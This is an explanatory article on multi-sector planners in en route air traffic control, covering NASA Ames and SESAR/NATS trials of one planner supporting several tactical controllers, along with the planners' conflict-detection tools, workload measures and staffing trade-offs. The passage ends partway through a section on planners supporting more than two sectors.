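# Multi-sector planners in air traffic control: NASA and SESAR research on one planner supporting several tactical controllers

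## What a multi-sector planner is and why it was proposed

A multi-sector planner (MSP) is an air traffic controller who plans traffic for several blocks of airspace, called sectors, at once, while a separate controller in each sector keeps aircraft safely apart. Researchers have used the name for two jobs. A shared planner does the ordinary planning work for two or more controllers who would otherwise each have their own planner. An area flow planner looks further ahead and changes the routes of selected aircraft before they overload a group of sectors. NATS, the main British provider of air traffic control, tested the shared planner for SESAR, the European research programme for modernising air traffic management. NASA's Ames Research Center in California simulated the area flow planner, with backing from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United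 States.

### The sector team

Both jobs come from how control centres divide their work in en route airspace, where aircraft fly between the climb away from one airport and the descent towards the next. A centre splits this airspace into sectors, each with borders on the map and usually a floor and a ceiling. A flight across a country passes through several sectors, and its pilots change radio frequency when the controller of one sector hands the flight to the controller of the next.

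A busy sector normally has two controllers. The tactical controller, whom later SESAR papers call the executive controller and Americans call the radar controller, watches the radar display and issues headings, levels and speeds to pilots. This controller must keep aircraft apart, which in most radar-covered en route airspace means at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The tactical controller deals with the next few minutes of flight and talks to pilots over a single radio channel, on which only one person can speak at a time.

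The planner controller sits alongside the tactical controller and works mainly on flights that have not arrived yet. Roughly ten or twenty minutes before a flight enters the sector, the planner checks where and at what level it is due to cross the boundary, compares it with the other traffic expected there, and agrees the entry conditions with the sector it is leaving. The planner does the same for the exit. If two aircraft are going to enter on converging tracks at the same level, the planner can ask the neighbouring sector to deliver one of them lower, so the tactical controller never has to deal with the problem. The closest American equivalent is the radar associate, or D-side.

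Controllers call such an agreement between sectors a coordination. Many coordinations need no conversation because a standing agreement already fixes, for example, the level at which all arrivals for a given airport cross a given boundary. Others take a telephone call, or an electronic offer that the other sector accepts or refuses. In either case the flight has an explicit entry and exit level for each sector, so the receiving team knows at what height to expect an aircraft that is still on another sector's frequency. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015), which closed the programme's main project on multi-sector planning, describes the planner and tactical pair as by far the prevailing arrangement in en route control, although a single controller does both jobs at quiet times.

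### From two controllers to four

Supervisors adjust the number of open sectors as traffic rises and falls through the day. When traffic is light, they combine neighbouring sectors under one team, which controllers call bandboxing. When it builds up, they split the sectors again and give each its own team. Two bandboxed sectors need two people, a planner and a tactical controller, and splitting them raises that to four.

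Traffic usually grows gradually past what one team can handle, but splitting the sector requires two more controllers at once. The case for a three-person team depends on the tactical controller reaching the limit before the planner does. Supporters say this is often what happens, and that the planner still has time to spare. If they are right, the second tactical controller added by a split relieves a real overload, while the second planner shares a job that one person was managing.

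The tactical controller's workload may reach its limit before the planner's because potential conflicts increase faster than the number of flights. Ten aircraft in a sector make 45 possible pairs, and fifteen make 105, so 50% more aircraft makes more than twice as many pairs. Most of those pairs never come near each other, and an experienced controller dismisses them at a glance, but resolving each conflict takes radio time. Planners also look for conflicts, but they do much of their work one flight at a time, and standing agreements cover a good part of that work.

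The argument will not hold everywhere, because in a sector where most flights need an individually negotiated level, the planner may run out of time first. Splitting a sector also creates work, since flights that cross the new boundary between the two halves need an agreed level there too. A shared planner avoids the telephone call that two planners would need, but has to work out both sides of the agreement alone. If the shared planner falls behind, both tactical controllers are affected.

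In the notation for these teams, 1P-1T means one planner with one tactical controller, 1P-2T means one planner with two, and 1P-nT means one planner with several. Ordinary teams need 2*n* people for *n* split sectors, while a team with one shared planner needs *n* + 1. Sharing a planner therefore reduces staff from four to three for two sectors, a saving of a quarter, and from eight to five for four sectors, a saving of three-eighths. The saving always stays below half because every sector keeps its tactical controller. A 1P-2T team thus achieves half of the maximum possible percentage saving, and each further sector adds less than the one before. The saving applies only during the hours when the sectors would otherwise be split with full teams.

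A shared planner can also increase capacity without adding staff. A supervisor with only three controllers on shift must ordinarily keep two sectors bandboxed and limit the traffic entering them. With a shared planner, the same three people can open both sectors. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's page on the 1P-2T team lists both capacity and cost efficiency among the benefits, along with safety.

### Two jobs under one name

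The shared planner belongs to the sector team and has the same time horizon and tasks as an ordinary planner. The purpose is to staff the sectors with fewer people or to open more sectors with the people available. The planner does not have to sit with the tactical controllers. *A Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Multi-Sector Planning Operations* (Smith, Lee and colleagues) describes an early American version in which the planner worked from a remote location as radar associate to several sectors. *An Evaluation of Two Multi-Sector Planner Concepts* (Lee, Prevôt and colleagues, 2006) called this version "Multi-D", after the D-side position, and compared it with a second version called "Area Flow".

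The area flow planner works outside the sector team and plans 30 to 60 minutes ahead. In today's American centres, neither sector controllers nor traffic managers focus on that period. Sector controllers concentrate on the aircraft they have or will soon receive. Traffic managers, in a separate unit of the same centre, plan hours ahead and manage whole streams of traffic, by holding flights on the ground or ordering every aircraft on a route to follow the one in front at a set distance. An area flow planner picks out a few aircraft heading for a crowded sector or a thunderstorm and proposes new routes for only those aircraft. The aim is to keep the traffic in each sector of the group simple enough for its controllers to manage, with less delay than restricting the whole stream would cause.

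In a 2009 simulation, Smith and colleagues assigned each member of the planning team a time period to manage. The area supervisor covered the next 30 minutes. The multi-sector planners covered 30 to 60 minutes ahead, focusing mostly on the first half of that period, and the traffic management coordinator worked beyond 45 minutes. Two multi-sector planners, one supervisor and one coordinator covered seven sectors between them. Because a planner and the coordinator could both be looking at the same aircraft 45 to 60 minutes ahead, they had to talk to each other before either changed its flight path.

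The two jobs have opposite effects on staffing. A shared planner replaces two or more planners, so a trial succeeds if the smaller team can handle the same traffic without overload. An area flow planner adds a position, which the centre has to justify with lighter sector workload, fewer delays or better avoidance of weather. Smith and colleagues designed their experiment around this extra staffing. Half of the runs had dedicated multi-sector planners, and in the other half the existing supervisor and coordinator did the same kind of planning. A good result for one job is therefore weak evidence for the other, even where both papers have "multi-sector planner" in the title.

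American and European work on the two roles overlaps. Americans tried a shared planner, called "Multi-D", and Europeans developed a role similar to the area flow planner, called the Extended ATC Planner. The SESAR Joint Undertaking places the Extended ATC Planner outside the sector team, linking planning for the wider European network with planning in the control room. The planner uses a display that predicts traffic two hours ahead, looks for "hotspots" where a sector is likely to become too busy or too complex, and arranges small changes to flights already in the air.

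### Origins

The idea dates from the mid-1990s in both North America and Europe. Smith and colleagues note that from the start the proposed duties varied with the local operation, the available technology and what people thought was wrong with the existing arrangement. This partly explains why one name came to cover two jobs.

Better technology made the proposals more practical in the following decade. Controllers could expect to send new routes to aircraft by data link instead of reading them out over the radio. Satellite navigation was making positions more accurate, and software was getting better at predicting conflicts and estimating how complex a sector would become. These advances made it more reasonable to change one aircraft's path 40 minutes before a problem and trust that the change would still make sense when the time came. Traffic forecasts also made the proposals seem more urgent.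 Smith and colleagues cite high-end estimates that American passenger numbers would more than double by 2025 and aircraft operations would triple. Operations did not come close to tripling, but a sector that overloads on summer afternoons is enough to justify the argument for either kind of planner.

The American programme began in 2004 under FAA sponsorship. A 2006 simulation compared the two versions, and the results favoured the area flow planner. From 2008, researchers at NASA Ames studied only that version, defining the planner's duties, tools and coordination with the rest of the centre. This work led to the 2009 simulation. *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Multi-Sector Planning in Mixed Equipage Airspace* (Smith, Prevot and colleagues, 2011) reported on a third study, set in airspace where only some aircraft carried the newer equipment.

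The main European project was SESAR's project 4.7.8, which NATS carried out with ENAIRE and DSNA, the Spanish and French providers. It had three strands. In the first, "coordinated boundaries", a shared planner keeps the traditional rule that every flight has an agreed level at every sector boundary, including those between the planner's own tactical controllers. The second, "collaborative control", relaxes that rule inside the group, so that tactical controllers coordinate only when a problem requires it. The third was the Extended ATC Planner. NATS spent the first two years on a version of the 1P-2T team that it could test quickly, because tactical controllers at the London control centre already had advanced conflict tools and only the planner lacked a matching set.

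### How researchers test a new controller position

Researchers don't test unproven team structures on passenger flights, so most of the evidence comes from human-in-the-loop simulation, which SESAR papers call real-time simulation. Working controllers sit at realistic consoles and handle simulated traffic at normal speed. Other people play the pilots, answering on the radio and entering the controllers' instructions into the computer, and others run the surrounding sectors. The researchers then repeat the same traffic with a different team structure and compare the results.

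Each run of the 2009 NASA simulation lasted 75 minutes and contained more than 1,000 aircraft, flown by ten pilots and a good deal of automation. Smith and colleagues prepared eight traffic scenarios and ran each once with dedicated multi-sector planners and once without, for sixteen runs in all. They also let each scenario play out with no controller input to see how bad the crowding would become. They made every scenario too difficult for the sector controllers to work without help from upstream. This is a sensible way to test whether planners can help, but it gives no estimate of how often a real centre would need them. Runs are expensive and therefore few, and with four scenarios of each type, only fairly large differences can be distinguished from chance.

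Simulators record aircraft counts, conflicts and radio calls automatically. Workload is harder to measure, so researchers mostly ask controllers to rate their own. The usual European method is Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA). Every few minutes during the run, a prompt appears and the controller presses a button from 1 (too little to do) to 5 (more than he or she can cope with). The frequent prompts catch short peaks that people forget by the end of a session. The NASA team in California used a similar method with prompts every three minutes, but its scale ran from 1 to 6, so its ratings are not directly comparable with European ones.

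Controllers complete three other scales after the run. On the Bedford scale, which British researchers devised for test pilots, the controller answers a few yes-or-no questions (could you complete the task? was the workload tolerable?) to reach a score from 1 to 10 that reflects how much spare capacity was left. The Controller Acceptance Rating Scale, or CARS, uses the same branching format to measure whether a controller would accept the system as a way of working. A high score is good on CARS but bad on Bedford. The China Lakes scale, named after an American naval test centre, covers situational awareness, meaning how complete a picture the controller had of the traffic and how well he or she could anticipate what came next. Situational awareness matters a good deal for a shared planner, who might feel comfortable with the workload and still have lost track of one of the two sectors.

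European projects also grade the maturity of a concept. At V1, researchers define the idea and look for signs that it could bring a benefit. At V2, they develop it with prototypes until they can judge whether it is feasible. V3, the last stage before industry builds the product, requires trials in conditions close to real operations. In the V1 exercise on collaborative control, held in Barcelona in December 2013, five controllers spent a week around a table with a map and model aeroplanes, while two experts acted as the computer and wrote predicted conflicts on whiteboards. Such an exercise can show how people would divide the work, but it doesn't produce capacity figures.

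The Extended ATC Planner moved from V1 to V2, partly through live trials in working control rooms, where daily changes in weather and staffing make results hard to compare. The SESAR Joint Undertaking graded only the team of one planner and two tactical controllers at V3. Collaborative control and the coordinated-boundaries team with more than two tactical controllers were still at V1 when the project closed in 2015. There had been no time in the schedule to run a trial of the latter.

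## How one planner coordinates flights for two tactical controllers

In the 1P-2T team that NATS designed for London, the planner makes the agreements for two sectors, and each tactical controller works one sector much as before. Planners in the surrounding sectors deal with the shared planner as they would with any other. The main change is at the boundary between the team's two sectors, where one person now does the work that two planners used to share.

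### One flight through both sectors

Suppose an eastbound flight enters the team's west sector at 33,000 feet, crosses into its east sector and leaves at 37,000 feet. The steps in this invented example are those of the London procedure.

The planner for the upstream sector, which handles the flight first, starts by offering it at 33,000 feet to the shared planner. A jet cruising at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so it is 80 to 160 nautical miles from the boundary ten to twenty minutes before crossing it.

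The shared planner checks 33,000 feet against the other traffic due in the west sector at that time. If the level looks clear, the planner accepts the offered 33,000 feet as the flight's entry level. If another aircraft will be in the way, the planner asks for a different level. Even when a standing agreement fixes the level, the planner needs to know whether the flight will cause trouble.

Next the planner sets the level at which the flight will cross the internal boundary between west and east. If each sector had its own planner, the west planner would offer the flight, and the east planner would check the offer and accept or refuse it. A shared planner handles both sides, so they look at the traffic on each side of the boundary, choose a level and enter it without needing another planner's agreement. The west tactical controller must get the flight to that level before it leaves the sector,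 and the east tactical controller will receive it at that level.

At the far side of the east sector, the planner returns to the usual method of offering the flight to the downstream sector, here at 37,000 feet, and waiting for an answer. If the downstream planner wants 35,000 feet instead, the shared planner may have to reconsider the internal level too.

The two tactical controllers then carry out the plan. The west controller tells the pilot to climb if the internal level requires it, keeps the aircraft away from other traffic, and near the boundary tells the pilot to change to the east controller's frequency. The east controller takes the flight to its exit level and hands it over in the same way. The two controllers don't have to telephone each other unless something goes wrong with the plan.

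According to the eATM Portal, the website of the European plan for modernising air traffic management, flights need no entry or exit coordination inside the shared planner's airspace. This is consistent with the coordinated-boundaries rule only if "coordination" means a negotiation between two people. The shared planner avoids that negotiation but must still choose a safe level for every flight that crosses the boundary between the two controllers' sectors.

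Removing the negotiation also removes a check. When a west planner offers a flight to an east planner, the east planner looks at the traffic before the agreement takes effect and has a good reason to refuse a bad offer. If a shared planner overlooks a crossing aircraft, or types 35,000 feet instead of 33,000, the conflict tools or one of the tactical controllers must catch the mistake.

### Moving work between the tactical controllers

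The flight's planning profile consists of its entry, internal and exit levels. The entry and exit levels depend on what the neighbouring sectors will accept. The planner alone sets the internal level, which determines how the work is divided between the two tactical controllers.

The example flight has to climb 4,000 feet somewhere between the two outer boundaries. At 1,000 feet a minute, the climb takes four minutes and about 32 nautical miles. Suppose westbound traffic occupies 34,000 and 36,000 feet, so the flight has to climb through both levels. The west controller has to find a gap in both if the planner sets the internal level at 37,000 feet, and the east controller has to if the planner leaves it at 33,000. If the planner sets it at 35,000 feet, each controller has to get the flight through one occupied level.

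The best choice depends on where the westbound aircraft will be and how busy each controller is. If the west sector is quiet and the opposing traffic will still be in the east when the flight arrives, a climb in the west avoids the problem. At other times, the planner can only decide which controller gets the harder task. A shared planner can see both sectors and move the climb without anyone's agreement. Two separate planners could reach the same answer, but each would have one tactical controller to protect, and the west planner might not know that the east controller was already struggling with three conflicts.

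However, the tactical controllers need to know the internal level early enough to act on it. If the planner changes it when the flight is five minutes from the boundary, the west controller has only 40 nautical miles in which to find a gap and complete the climb. The planner can also misjudge which controller has time to spare, because workload is harder to see on a screen than the number of aircraft. A controller with six flights in awkward positions may be busier than a colleague with ten in a neat row.

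Plans also change in flight. A pilot may ask for a lower level to escape turbulence, or the west controller may stop a climb halfway because another aircraft has turned. The planner can amend the internal level alone, which is quicker than renegotiating with another planner. If the exit level no longer works, the planner must still renegotiate it with the downstream sector, possibly while the other tactical controller needs help.

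### Why some pairs of sectors suit one planner better than others

The planner's work depends heavily on how many flights cross both sectors. Every flight needs an entry level and an exit level at the outer edge of the pair, and a flight that crosses both sectors also needs a level for crossing between them. Both tactical controllers count that flight, but the planner counts it only once. For example, if each tactical controller handles 12 flights, the planner handles 24 if none cross both sectors and fewer if some do.

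| Flights crossing both sectors | Flights for the planner | External levels | Internal levels | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 2 | 22 | 44 | 2 | 46 |
| 8 | 16 | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 12 | 36 |

Each tactical controller has 12 flights in every row. If the two controllers share two flights, the planner has 22 flights, with 44 external and 2 internal levels to settle. If they share eight, the planner has 16 flights, with 32 external and 8 internal levels. An ordinary planner for one of these sectors would have 12 flights and 24 levels, so the shared planner has 92% more levels to settle in the first case and 67% more in the second.

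In general, if *x* flights cross both sectors, the planner has 24 − *x* flights, 48 − 2*x* external levels and *x* internal ones. Each additional shared flight removes two external levels and adds one internal level, so it lightens the planner's job unless an internal level takes more than twice as much work as an external one. An internal level should usually take less work than an external one, because the planner has no one to negotiate with. It could take more where the internal boundary runs through a busy crossing point and the planner has to study the traffic in two sectors before choosing a level.

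The comparison is different for a supervisor considering whether to split two bandboxed sectors, because the planner of the combined sector already has all the external levels. Opening the second tactical position adds only the internal ones, which means 2 levels on top of 44 in the first pair and 8 on top of 32 in the second. The second pair, which has more common traffic, has the larger increase but the smaller total, 40 compared with 46.

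Some levels are harder to arrange than others, and a simple count doesn't show this. If standing agreements cover three-quarters of the 44 external levels in the first pair, the planner has 11 left to arrange individually with other sectors. If they cover only a quarter of the 32 in the second pair, the planner has 24. The second pair looked easier in the table, but in this case it leaves the planner more than twice as many levels to arrange individually.

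Timing matters too, because a planner who can manage sixteen flights spread evenly over an hour may not manage sixteen in a quarter of an hour. SESAR's tabletop exercise on collaborative control used the airspace around Barcelona, where the SESAR Joint Undertaking notes that traffic comes in bunches because tour operators use Palma as a hub and synchronise their flights to and from central and northern Europe. A shared planner would be most at risk of overload when bunches reached both sectors together, because the offers for both would arrive at once. If one sector's peak came twenty minutes after the other's, the same planner might cope with both.

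A centre therefore has to assess a shared planner for each pair of sectors, and perhaps for particular hours, since traffic that flows through both sectors in the morning may flow through only one in the evening. In NATS's London simulation, eight controllers, all qualified on the sectors concerned, worked several combinations drawn from nine of the centre's sectors. Some of these sectors were high, with mostly cruising traffic, and others were at intermediate levels, where flights climb out of the London area or descend towards it. This range makes the result more useful than a test of one favourable pair, though nine sectors at one centre are still a small sample of European airspace.

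### The planner's tools

London's tactical controllers already had conflict tools from iFACTS, a NATS system. The planner's matching tools came from a related SESAR project. They look further ahead than iFACTS and use the levels planned for each flight.

In the older check, the system picked out other flights planned at the same level as an offered flight, and the planner had to work out whether any of them would be near it. For an offer at 33,000 feet, the system might list four flights. One might be leaving the sector before the new flight entered, another might be 100 miles to the north, and a third might be ahead on the same route and flying faster, leaving only the fourth as a possible conflict. An experienced planner can sort through such a list quickly but has to do so for every offer, and a shared planner receives offers for two sectors.

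Medium-term conflict detection (MTCD) software does much of that sorting. It uses each aircraft's position, speed, route and planned levels to estimate where the aircraft will be, minute by minute. It then compares the predicted paths in pairs, finds where each pair comes closest, and flags the pairs that come too close. Controllers call a flagged pair an interaction because it may need no action.

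The planner uses the predictions through two functions, "Look-See" and "What-If". Look-See checks a level that someone has already proposed and shows any conflicting traffic. What-If lets the planner test another level before offering it. In the example, the planner might use Look-See on the offer at 33,000 feet, find an interaction with an aircraft crossing from the north, and then test 31,000 feet with What-If. If the lower level is clear, the planner can propose it to the upstream sector with some confidence. With level matching alone, the planner would have to repeat the mental exercise for each alternative, and a busy planner might settle for the first one that looked acceptable.

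The planner can also use What-If to choose an internal level, testing 33,000, 35,000 and 37,000 feet to see which interactions appear in the west sector and which in the east. The tool does not measure how busy the two tactical controllers are, so the planner still has to decide which of them should take the climb.

### Why the planning threshold is 15 nautical miles

The planning tools flag aircraft that they predict will pass within 15 nautical miles of each other. The minimum separation is five miles, and the extra ten allow for errors in the prediction. If the forecast headwind is wrong by 20 knots, an aircraft will be five miles from its predicted position after fifteen minutes. The other aircraft has its own error, and the two may add up, so a pair predicted to pass 12 miles apart could end up much closer.

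Two aircraft that pass 12 miles apart are safe, but the tactical controller may have to watch them for several minutes to be sure they will. The planner can sometimes remove the need for this monitoring with a small change of level at the sector boundary, which helps the controller even if the aircraft would not have broken a separation rule.

With the wide threshold, the planner's tools flag many interactions that would never have become a loss of separation. In a simple model where aircraft at one level fly straight across a sector on unrelated tracks, the number of pairs passing within a given distance rises in proportion to that distance. A 15-mile threshold would then flag about three times as many pairs as a five-mile one. Even with perfect predictions, two out of three flagged pairs would have stayed more than five miles apart without intervention. Real aircraft follow routes, so the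 true ratio varies from sector to sector.

### Showing two sectors to one planner

The tools also draw interaction vectors on the radar display, because a list of callsigns with predicted distances would take too long to interpret. These lines link the warning to the aircraft concerned and show where along their routes the aircraft will come close. The planner can quickly see whether the two will meet head-on or converge slowly, and in which of the two sectors. The sector matters more to a shared planner than to an ordinary one, because it determines which tactical controller must deal with the problem.

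Electronic flight strips show the planning profile. A flight strip is the controller's working record of one aircraft, traditionally paper in a plastic holder. An ordinary planner needs an entry level and an exit level on it. The strips for the 1P-2T team have three level fields, for entry, internal boundary and exit, so the planner can read the whole profile on one line. In the example they would show 33,000, 35,000 and 37,000 feet. If the downstream sector then required 33,000 feet at the exit, the planner would see at once that the climb to 35,000 feet no longer made sense.

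The planner also has left and right sector views, which separate the two tactical controllers' traffic. A conflict between two aircraft in the west is irrelevant to the east controller, and showing all traffic on one display would make both sectors harder to read. Near the internal boundary, however, an aircraft about to leave the west can conflict with one that has just entered the east, and a planner who looks at each sector separately may see only one of them.

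The planner can pass information to a tactical controller with a point-out, which highlights a selected aircraft on the controller's display. In an ordinary team, the planner can lean over and point at the screen, or wait for a pause in the radio traffic. A shared planner works with two controllers, and either may be talking to a pilot when the planner notices something. The planner can properly follow only one radio frequency at a time. A point-out does not interrupt the controller, but it carries less information than speech, so the controller has to work out why the planner marked the aircraft.

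The last tool is a non-conformance alert, which appears when an aircraft's actual path or level no longer matches the one predicted by the system. If the west controller turns a flight 30 degrees to avoid a thunderstorm and the system still has it on its original route, every interaction calculated for that flight may be wrong. The alert partly makes up for the shared planner not having heard the instruction, because it shows that something has changed. The planner can then ask why, or wait for the tactical controller to update the system.

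The London controllers found that a three-person team could manage high levels of traffic with these tools. The SESAR Joint Undertaking calls support for the planner crucial and says the tools must "significantly reduce" the work of setting safe levels with the surrounding sectors. The eATM Portal lists better planning tools as a requirement for keeping the shared planner's workload comfortable once the tactical controllers have more than light traffic. The London result therefore applies to a team with conflict prediction on all three screens, and a centre that still relied on level matching could not use it to justify giving up a planner.

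### False alarms and missed conflicts

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, in its report on the project that developed the planning tools, names irrelevant detections as one of the main drawbacks of earlier medium-term conflict detection (MTCD). A planner with one sector can tolerate a fair number of them. The same rate is a bigger problem for a shared planner, because the tool is checking the traffic of two sectors and the planner has less time to dismiss each false alarm.

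In the example of two sectors with eight flights in common, suppose that the 40 levels fall within half an hour and that 4 of them would cause a real problem. Suppose also that the tool flags all 4, along with a quarter of the 36 harmless ones. The planner then gets 13 warnings, 9 of them false. If each false warning takes 30 seconds to examine and dismiss, together they take up four and a half minutes, or 15% of the planner's time. These figures are also invented, but they show that a tool can classify most levels correctly and still give mostly false warnings, because real problems are rare.

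False alarms also affect the flights. A planner who has no time to investigate a warning may ask for a different flight level as a precaution. The upstream controller then has to move an aircraft that had no conflict, and the aircraft may burn more fuel at a lower level than the airline wanted. If false alarms are frequent, planners start to discount all warnings, including the correct ones.

Making the tool less sensitive reduces false warnings, but the tool will then miss some real conflicts. In the example, a stricter setting might cut the false warnings from nine to three and save three minutes, but miss one of the four real problems. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the missed one. A planner who is about to accept a level and sees no warning has little reason to look further, and a shared planner has less time than most to do so. A tactical controller must then find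 the conflict later and solve it with less room. A conflict found fifteen minutes ahead may need only one change to an entry level. With three minutes left, two jets flying towards each other at 480 knots each are only 48 nautical miles apart, and the controller has to turn or climb at least one of them by radio, perhaps while busy with other work.

The tactical controller's own tools can catch a conflict that the planner's tools miss. This safeguard is weaker if both sets of tools use the same wind forecast or flight data, because one error could hide the conflict from both.

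Better predictions reduce both kinds of mistake, but they are hardest to make for climbing and descending aircraft, which make up much of the traffic in the intermediate sectors around London. Rates of climb vary with an aircraft's weight, and the ground system may not have an accurate figure for that. After four minutes, an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute has gained 6,000 feet and one climbing at 2,500 has gained 10,000. If the software allows for that whole range, it will flag traffic at levels far from the aircraft's own, but if it assumes one typical rate, it will miss conflicts when the aircraft climbs faster or slower.

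Some false alarms occur because the system doesn't account for local procedure. Two arrivals may appear to converge at one level when a standing agreement requires one of them to descend well before they meet. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes balancing false alarms against missed conflicts as onerous, and says it requires filters that match the controllers' actual responsibilities, down to the procedures of individual sectors. The system also has to send each warning to the right person. It should not warn the east controller about a conflict that the west controller will resolve before the boundary, but the planner may need to know about it if the solution changes the internal level. Moving the tools to another centre therefore takes a lot of work. Even with the same software, the centre would have to write and test rules for its own sectors, and redo some of that work whenever it redrew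 a boundary or changed a standing agreement.

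## Planner and tactical workload in the 2012 London simulation

In 2012, NATS tested whether one planner with these tools could keep up with two busy tactical controllers. The exercise, SESAR's VP-304, lasted twelve days, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, and its eight controllers all came from NATS. The SESAR Joint Undertaking rated the 1P-2T team at V1 when the project began and at V3 when it closed, and VP-304 was the full-scale trial that supported the higher rating.

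The controllers tried out a team structure that SESAR considered nearly ready for industry, but the planner's tools were still prototypes. NATS tested the tools at the V2 maturity level in a companion exercise, VP-172.

### What the exercise found

NATS assessed where the 1P-2T team could be used, whether controllers accepted it and how it affected workload and productivity. The SESAR Joint Undertaking concluded that the three-person team could control high levels of traffic satisfactorily, with both tactical controllers busy. Under the traditional rule, which the team kept, each flight that crossed both sectors still needed an agreed level at the internal boundary. The planner's job was therefore no easier than under the coordinated-boundaries method in daily use.

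This verdict is given without workload ratings, so it could describe very different experiences for a planner. For example, two planners might each give 30 ISA ratings in an hour, one pressing 3 every time and the other pressing 3 sixteen times and 5 fourteen times. Both would have a median (middle) rating of 3, but the second would have been unable to cope for nearly half the hour. A centre would need to know how often the planner's ratings were high as well as what they typically were.

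### When three people are better than two or four

A 1P-2T team has three controllers, so a centre has to compare it with both conventional arrangements, a bandboxed team of two and a pair of split teams with four controllers in total.

When traffic overloads the bandboxed tactical controller, adding a second tactical controller should bring relief. The planner, however, keeps all the existing work and must also set levels at the new internal boundary. If the planner's workload rises sharply as a result, the team has only moved the overload from the tactical controller to the planner.

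The comparison with split teams matters when traffic leaves both of their planners with spare time. One planner doing the work of two will almost certainly have a higher workload, and the extra work has to fit into that spare time. A rise from 2 to 3 on the ISA scale would mean that the planner is using the spare time, which is the aim of the concept, but a rise from 4 to 5 would mean that the planner can no longer cope and both tactical controllers lose their support at once.

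The two comparisons give the lowest and highest traffic levels at which a 1P-2T team is useful. Suppose a bandboxed tactical controller can manage 30 flights an hour and a shared planner can manage 40. The supervisor then needs two people below 30 flights an hour, three between 30 and 40, and four above 40. If the shared planner could manage only 28, there would be no such range, because the planner would be overloaded before a second tactical controller was needed.

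New tools can widen or narrow this range, depending on who gets them. If software for the tactical controller raises the bandboxed limit from 30 flights to 34, the three-person range shrinks from ten flights to six, because two people can handle more traffic before a third is needed. If software instead raises the planner's limit from 40 flights to 46, the range grows from ten flights to sixteen.

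How fast traffic builds up also matters. If the hourly flight count rises by four each hour, it takes two and a half hours to go from 30 to 40, so a three-person team is well worth setting up. If the count jumps from 28 to 45 within half an hour, it makes more sense for the supervisor to go straight to four people, because each change of team requires a handover just as the sectors are getting busier.

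### The tactical controllers' workload

Tactical controllers have less work under 1P-2T than in the bandboxed team almost by design, because two controllers divide the aircraft that one bandboxed controller handles on a single frequency. Each has slightly more than half the work, since flights that cross both sectors need attention from both controllers and a change of frequency. The reduction should still be considerable in traffic heavy enough to overload one person.

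The comparison with the split team is the harder test. Each tactical controller has the same sector, boundary and kind of traffic in both arrangements, so any difference in tactical workload should come from the planner. The tactical ratings are therefore a check on the planner's. A shared planner under pressure can keep pressing 2 or 3, a comfortable rating, by accepting every level that neighbouring sectors offer and leaving the tactical controllers to resolve the resulting conflicts. An acceptable planner rating supports the concept only if the tactical controllers' workload has not risen as a result.

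SESAR judged the overall performance of the whole team in the London exercise. Its judgement would be hard to defend if the planner had simply passed work on to the tactical controllers, but it doesn't rule out a modest increase in a tactical controller's workload in particular runs.

### Testing the decision to use three people

A supervisor would open a third position only when the traffic called for it. A poor result at a traffic level where a centre would use four people is therefore weak evidence about how a shared planner performs at the traffic levels it suits, and researchers have good reason to look at those levels separately.

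Deciding after the runs which traffic was unsuitable for a shared planner can bias the workload results. A planner who has had a very difficult run may say, perhaps correctly, that the traffic was unsuitable. But if researchers then exclude that run, the remaining runs will show a comfortable workload regardless of the concept's merits, because discomfort was part of the reason for excluding runs.

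A supervisor in a real control room also has to decide in advance, from a traffic forecast. Researchers can imitate this by setting a rule before the runs begin. They might call a pair of sectors suitable if the forecast is for 30 to 40 flights an hour and standing agreements cover at least half of the levels. They could then check whether the planner coped in the runs that met the rule and struggled in the others. This would test both the concept and the supervisor's ability to recognise when to use it.

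### Prototype tools and unfamiliar work

The planner's tools were prototypes, and software faults can make a shared planner's work look harder or easier than it would be with reliable tools. Often they make it look harder. If conflict prediction fails for five minutes, the planner has to work out conflicts mentally for two sectors. But if a tool fails to show a conflict, the planner does not try to resolve it, and the planner's workload rating stays low until somebody else discovers the problem. Only faults that add work are therefore a safe reason to expect the concept to perform better with reliable tools.

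A more serious difficulty is that the London controllers had at most twelve days in the exercise to get used to the new team. Some of their workload probably came from learning new tools, a new strip layout and a new way of dividing attention.

The order of the runs can bias a comparison between a shared planner and a conventional team. If controllers work the traffic with a conventional team first, the shared planner benefits from their practice and perhaps from their memory of where the awkward flights were. The opposite order favours the conventional team. Alternating the order removes much of this bias when there are many runs but less when there are only a few, especially if people learn quickly in the first few days and slowly after that.

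A short trial may well understate what a trained team could do, because a centre would give controllers more than a few days of practice before using a shared planner. New working methods nearly always feel harder at first, and this one probably does too.

However, practice with the tools should also help a conventional planner who has them. Practice affects the comparison between team structures only through how much more it helps the shared planner than the conventional one. Measuring that difference would mean training both teams until their ratings stop changing and then comparing them, which would take many more days in the simulator.

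Practice also cannot remove all of the added work. It speeds up each decision, so a planner who takes 20 seconds instead of 30 to choose a flight level can make 50% more of these decisions in the same time. But practice doesn't shorten the wait when a neighbouring sector takes a minute to answer a request.

### What the saving is worth

A shared planner saves one controller in four while on duty, but much less over a whole day. For example, if a centre keeps a pair of sectors bandboxed for ten hours and split for eight, it needs 20 controller-hours for the first period and 32 for the second, or 52 in all. If a shared planner can replace the two planners for three of the eight split hours, the centre saves three controller-hours, just under 6%. If the supervisor also opens a third position for two hours when two people would have managed, that adds two controller-hours and reduces the net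 saving to one.

The third position still has value for safety if those two hours were when the bandboxed tactical controller was struggling. But the centre has to decide whether it wants to cut controller-hours or provide extra help, because it cannot count the same hour as both.

Based on the London result, SESAR moved on to teams with more than two tactical controllers. SESAR's *Multi-Sector Planning En-route* (2022) lists the 1P-2T team as an implementation objective. An individual centre still needs to know how many hours per week its own sectors have too much traffic for one tactical controller but not too much for one planner.

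## How many tactical controllers one planner can support

A third tactical controller raises the staff saving from a quarter to a third, because four people then do work that would otherwise take six. The planner takes on another sector's flights without extra help. The London trial showed that one planner could manage two sectors but did not measure how much time that planner would have had for a third.

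### Why the planner's work keeps growing

A flight that crosses *k* of the group's sectors passes *k* − 1 internal boundaries. When these boundaries are coordinated, the planner sets a level at each one, plus an entry and an exit level at the outer edge, for a total of *k* + 1 levels per flight. If 30 flights each cross three sectors in an hour, the planner sets 60 external levels and 60 internal ones.

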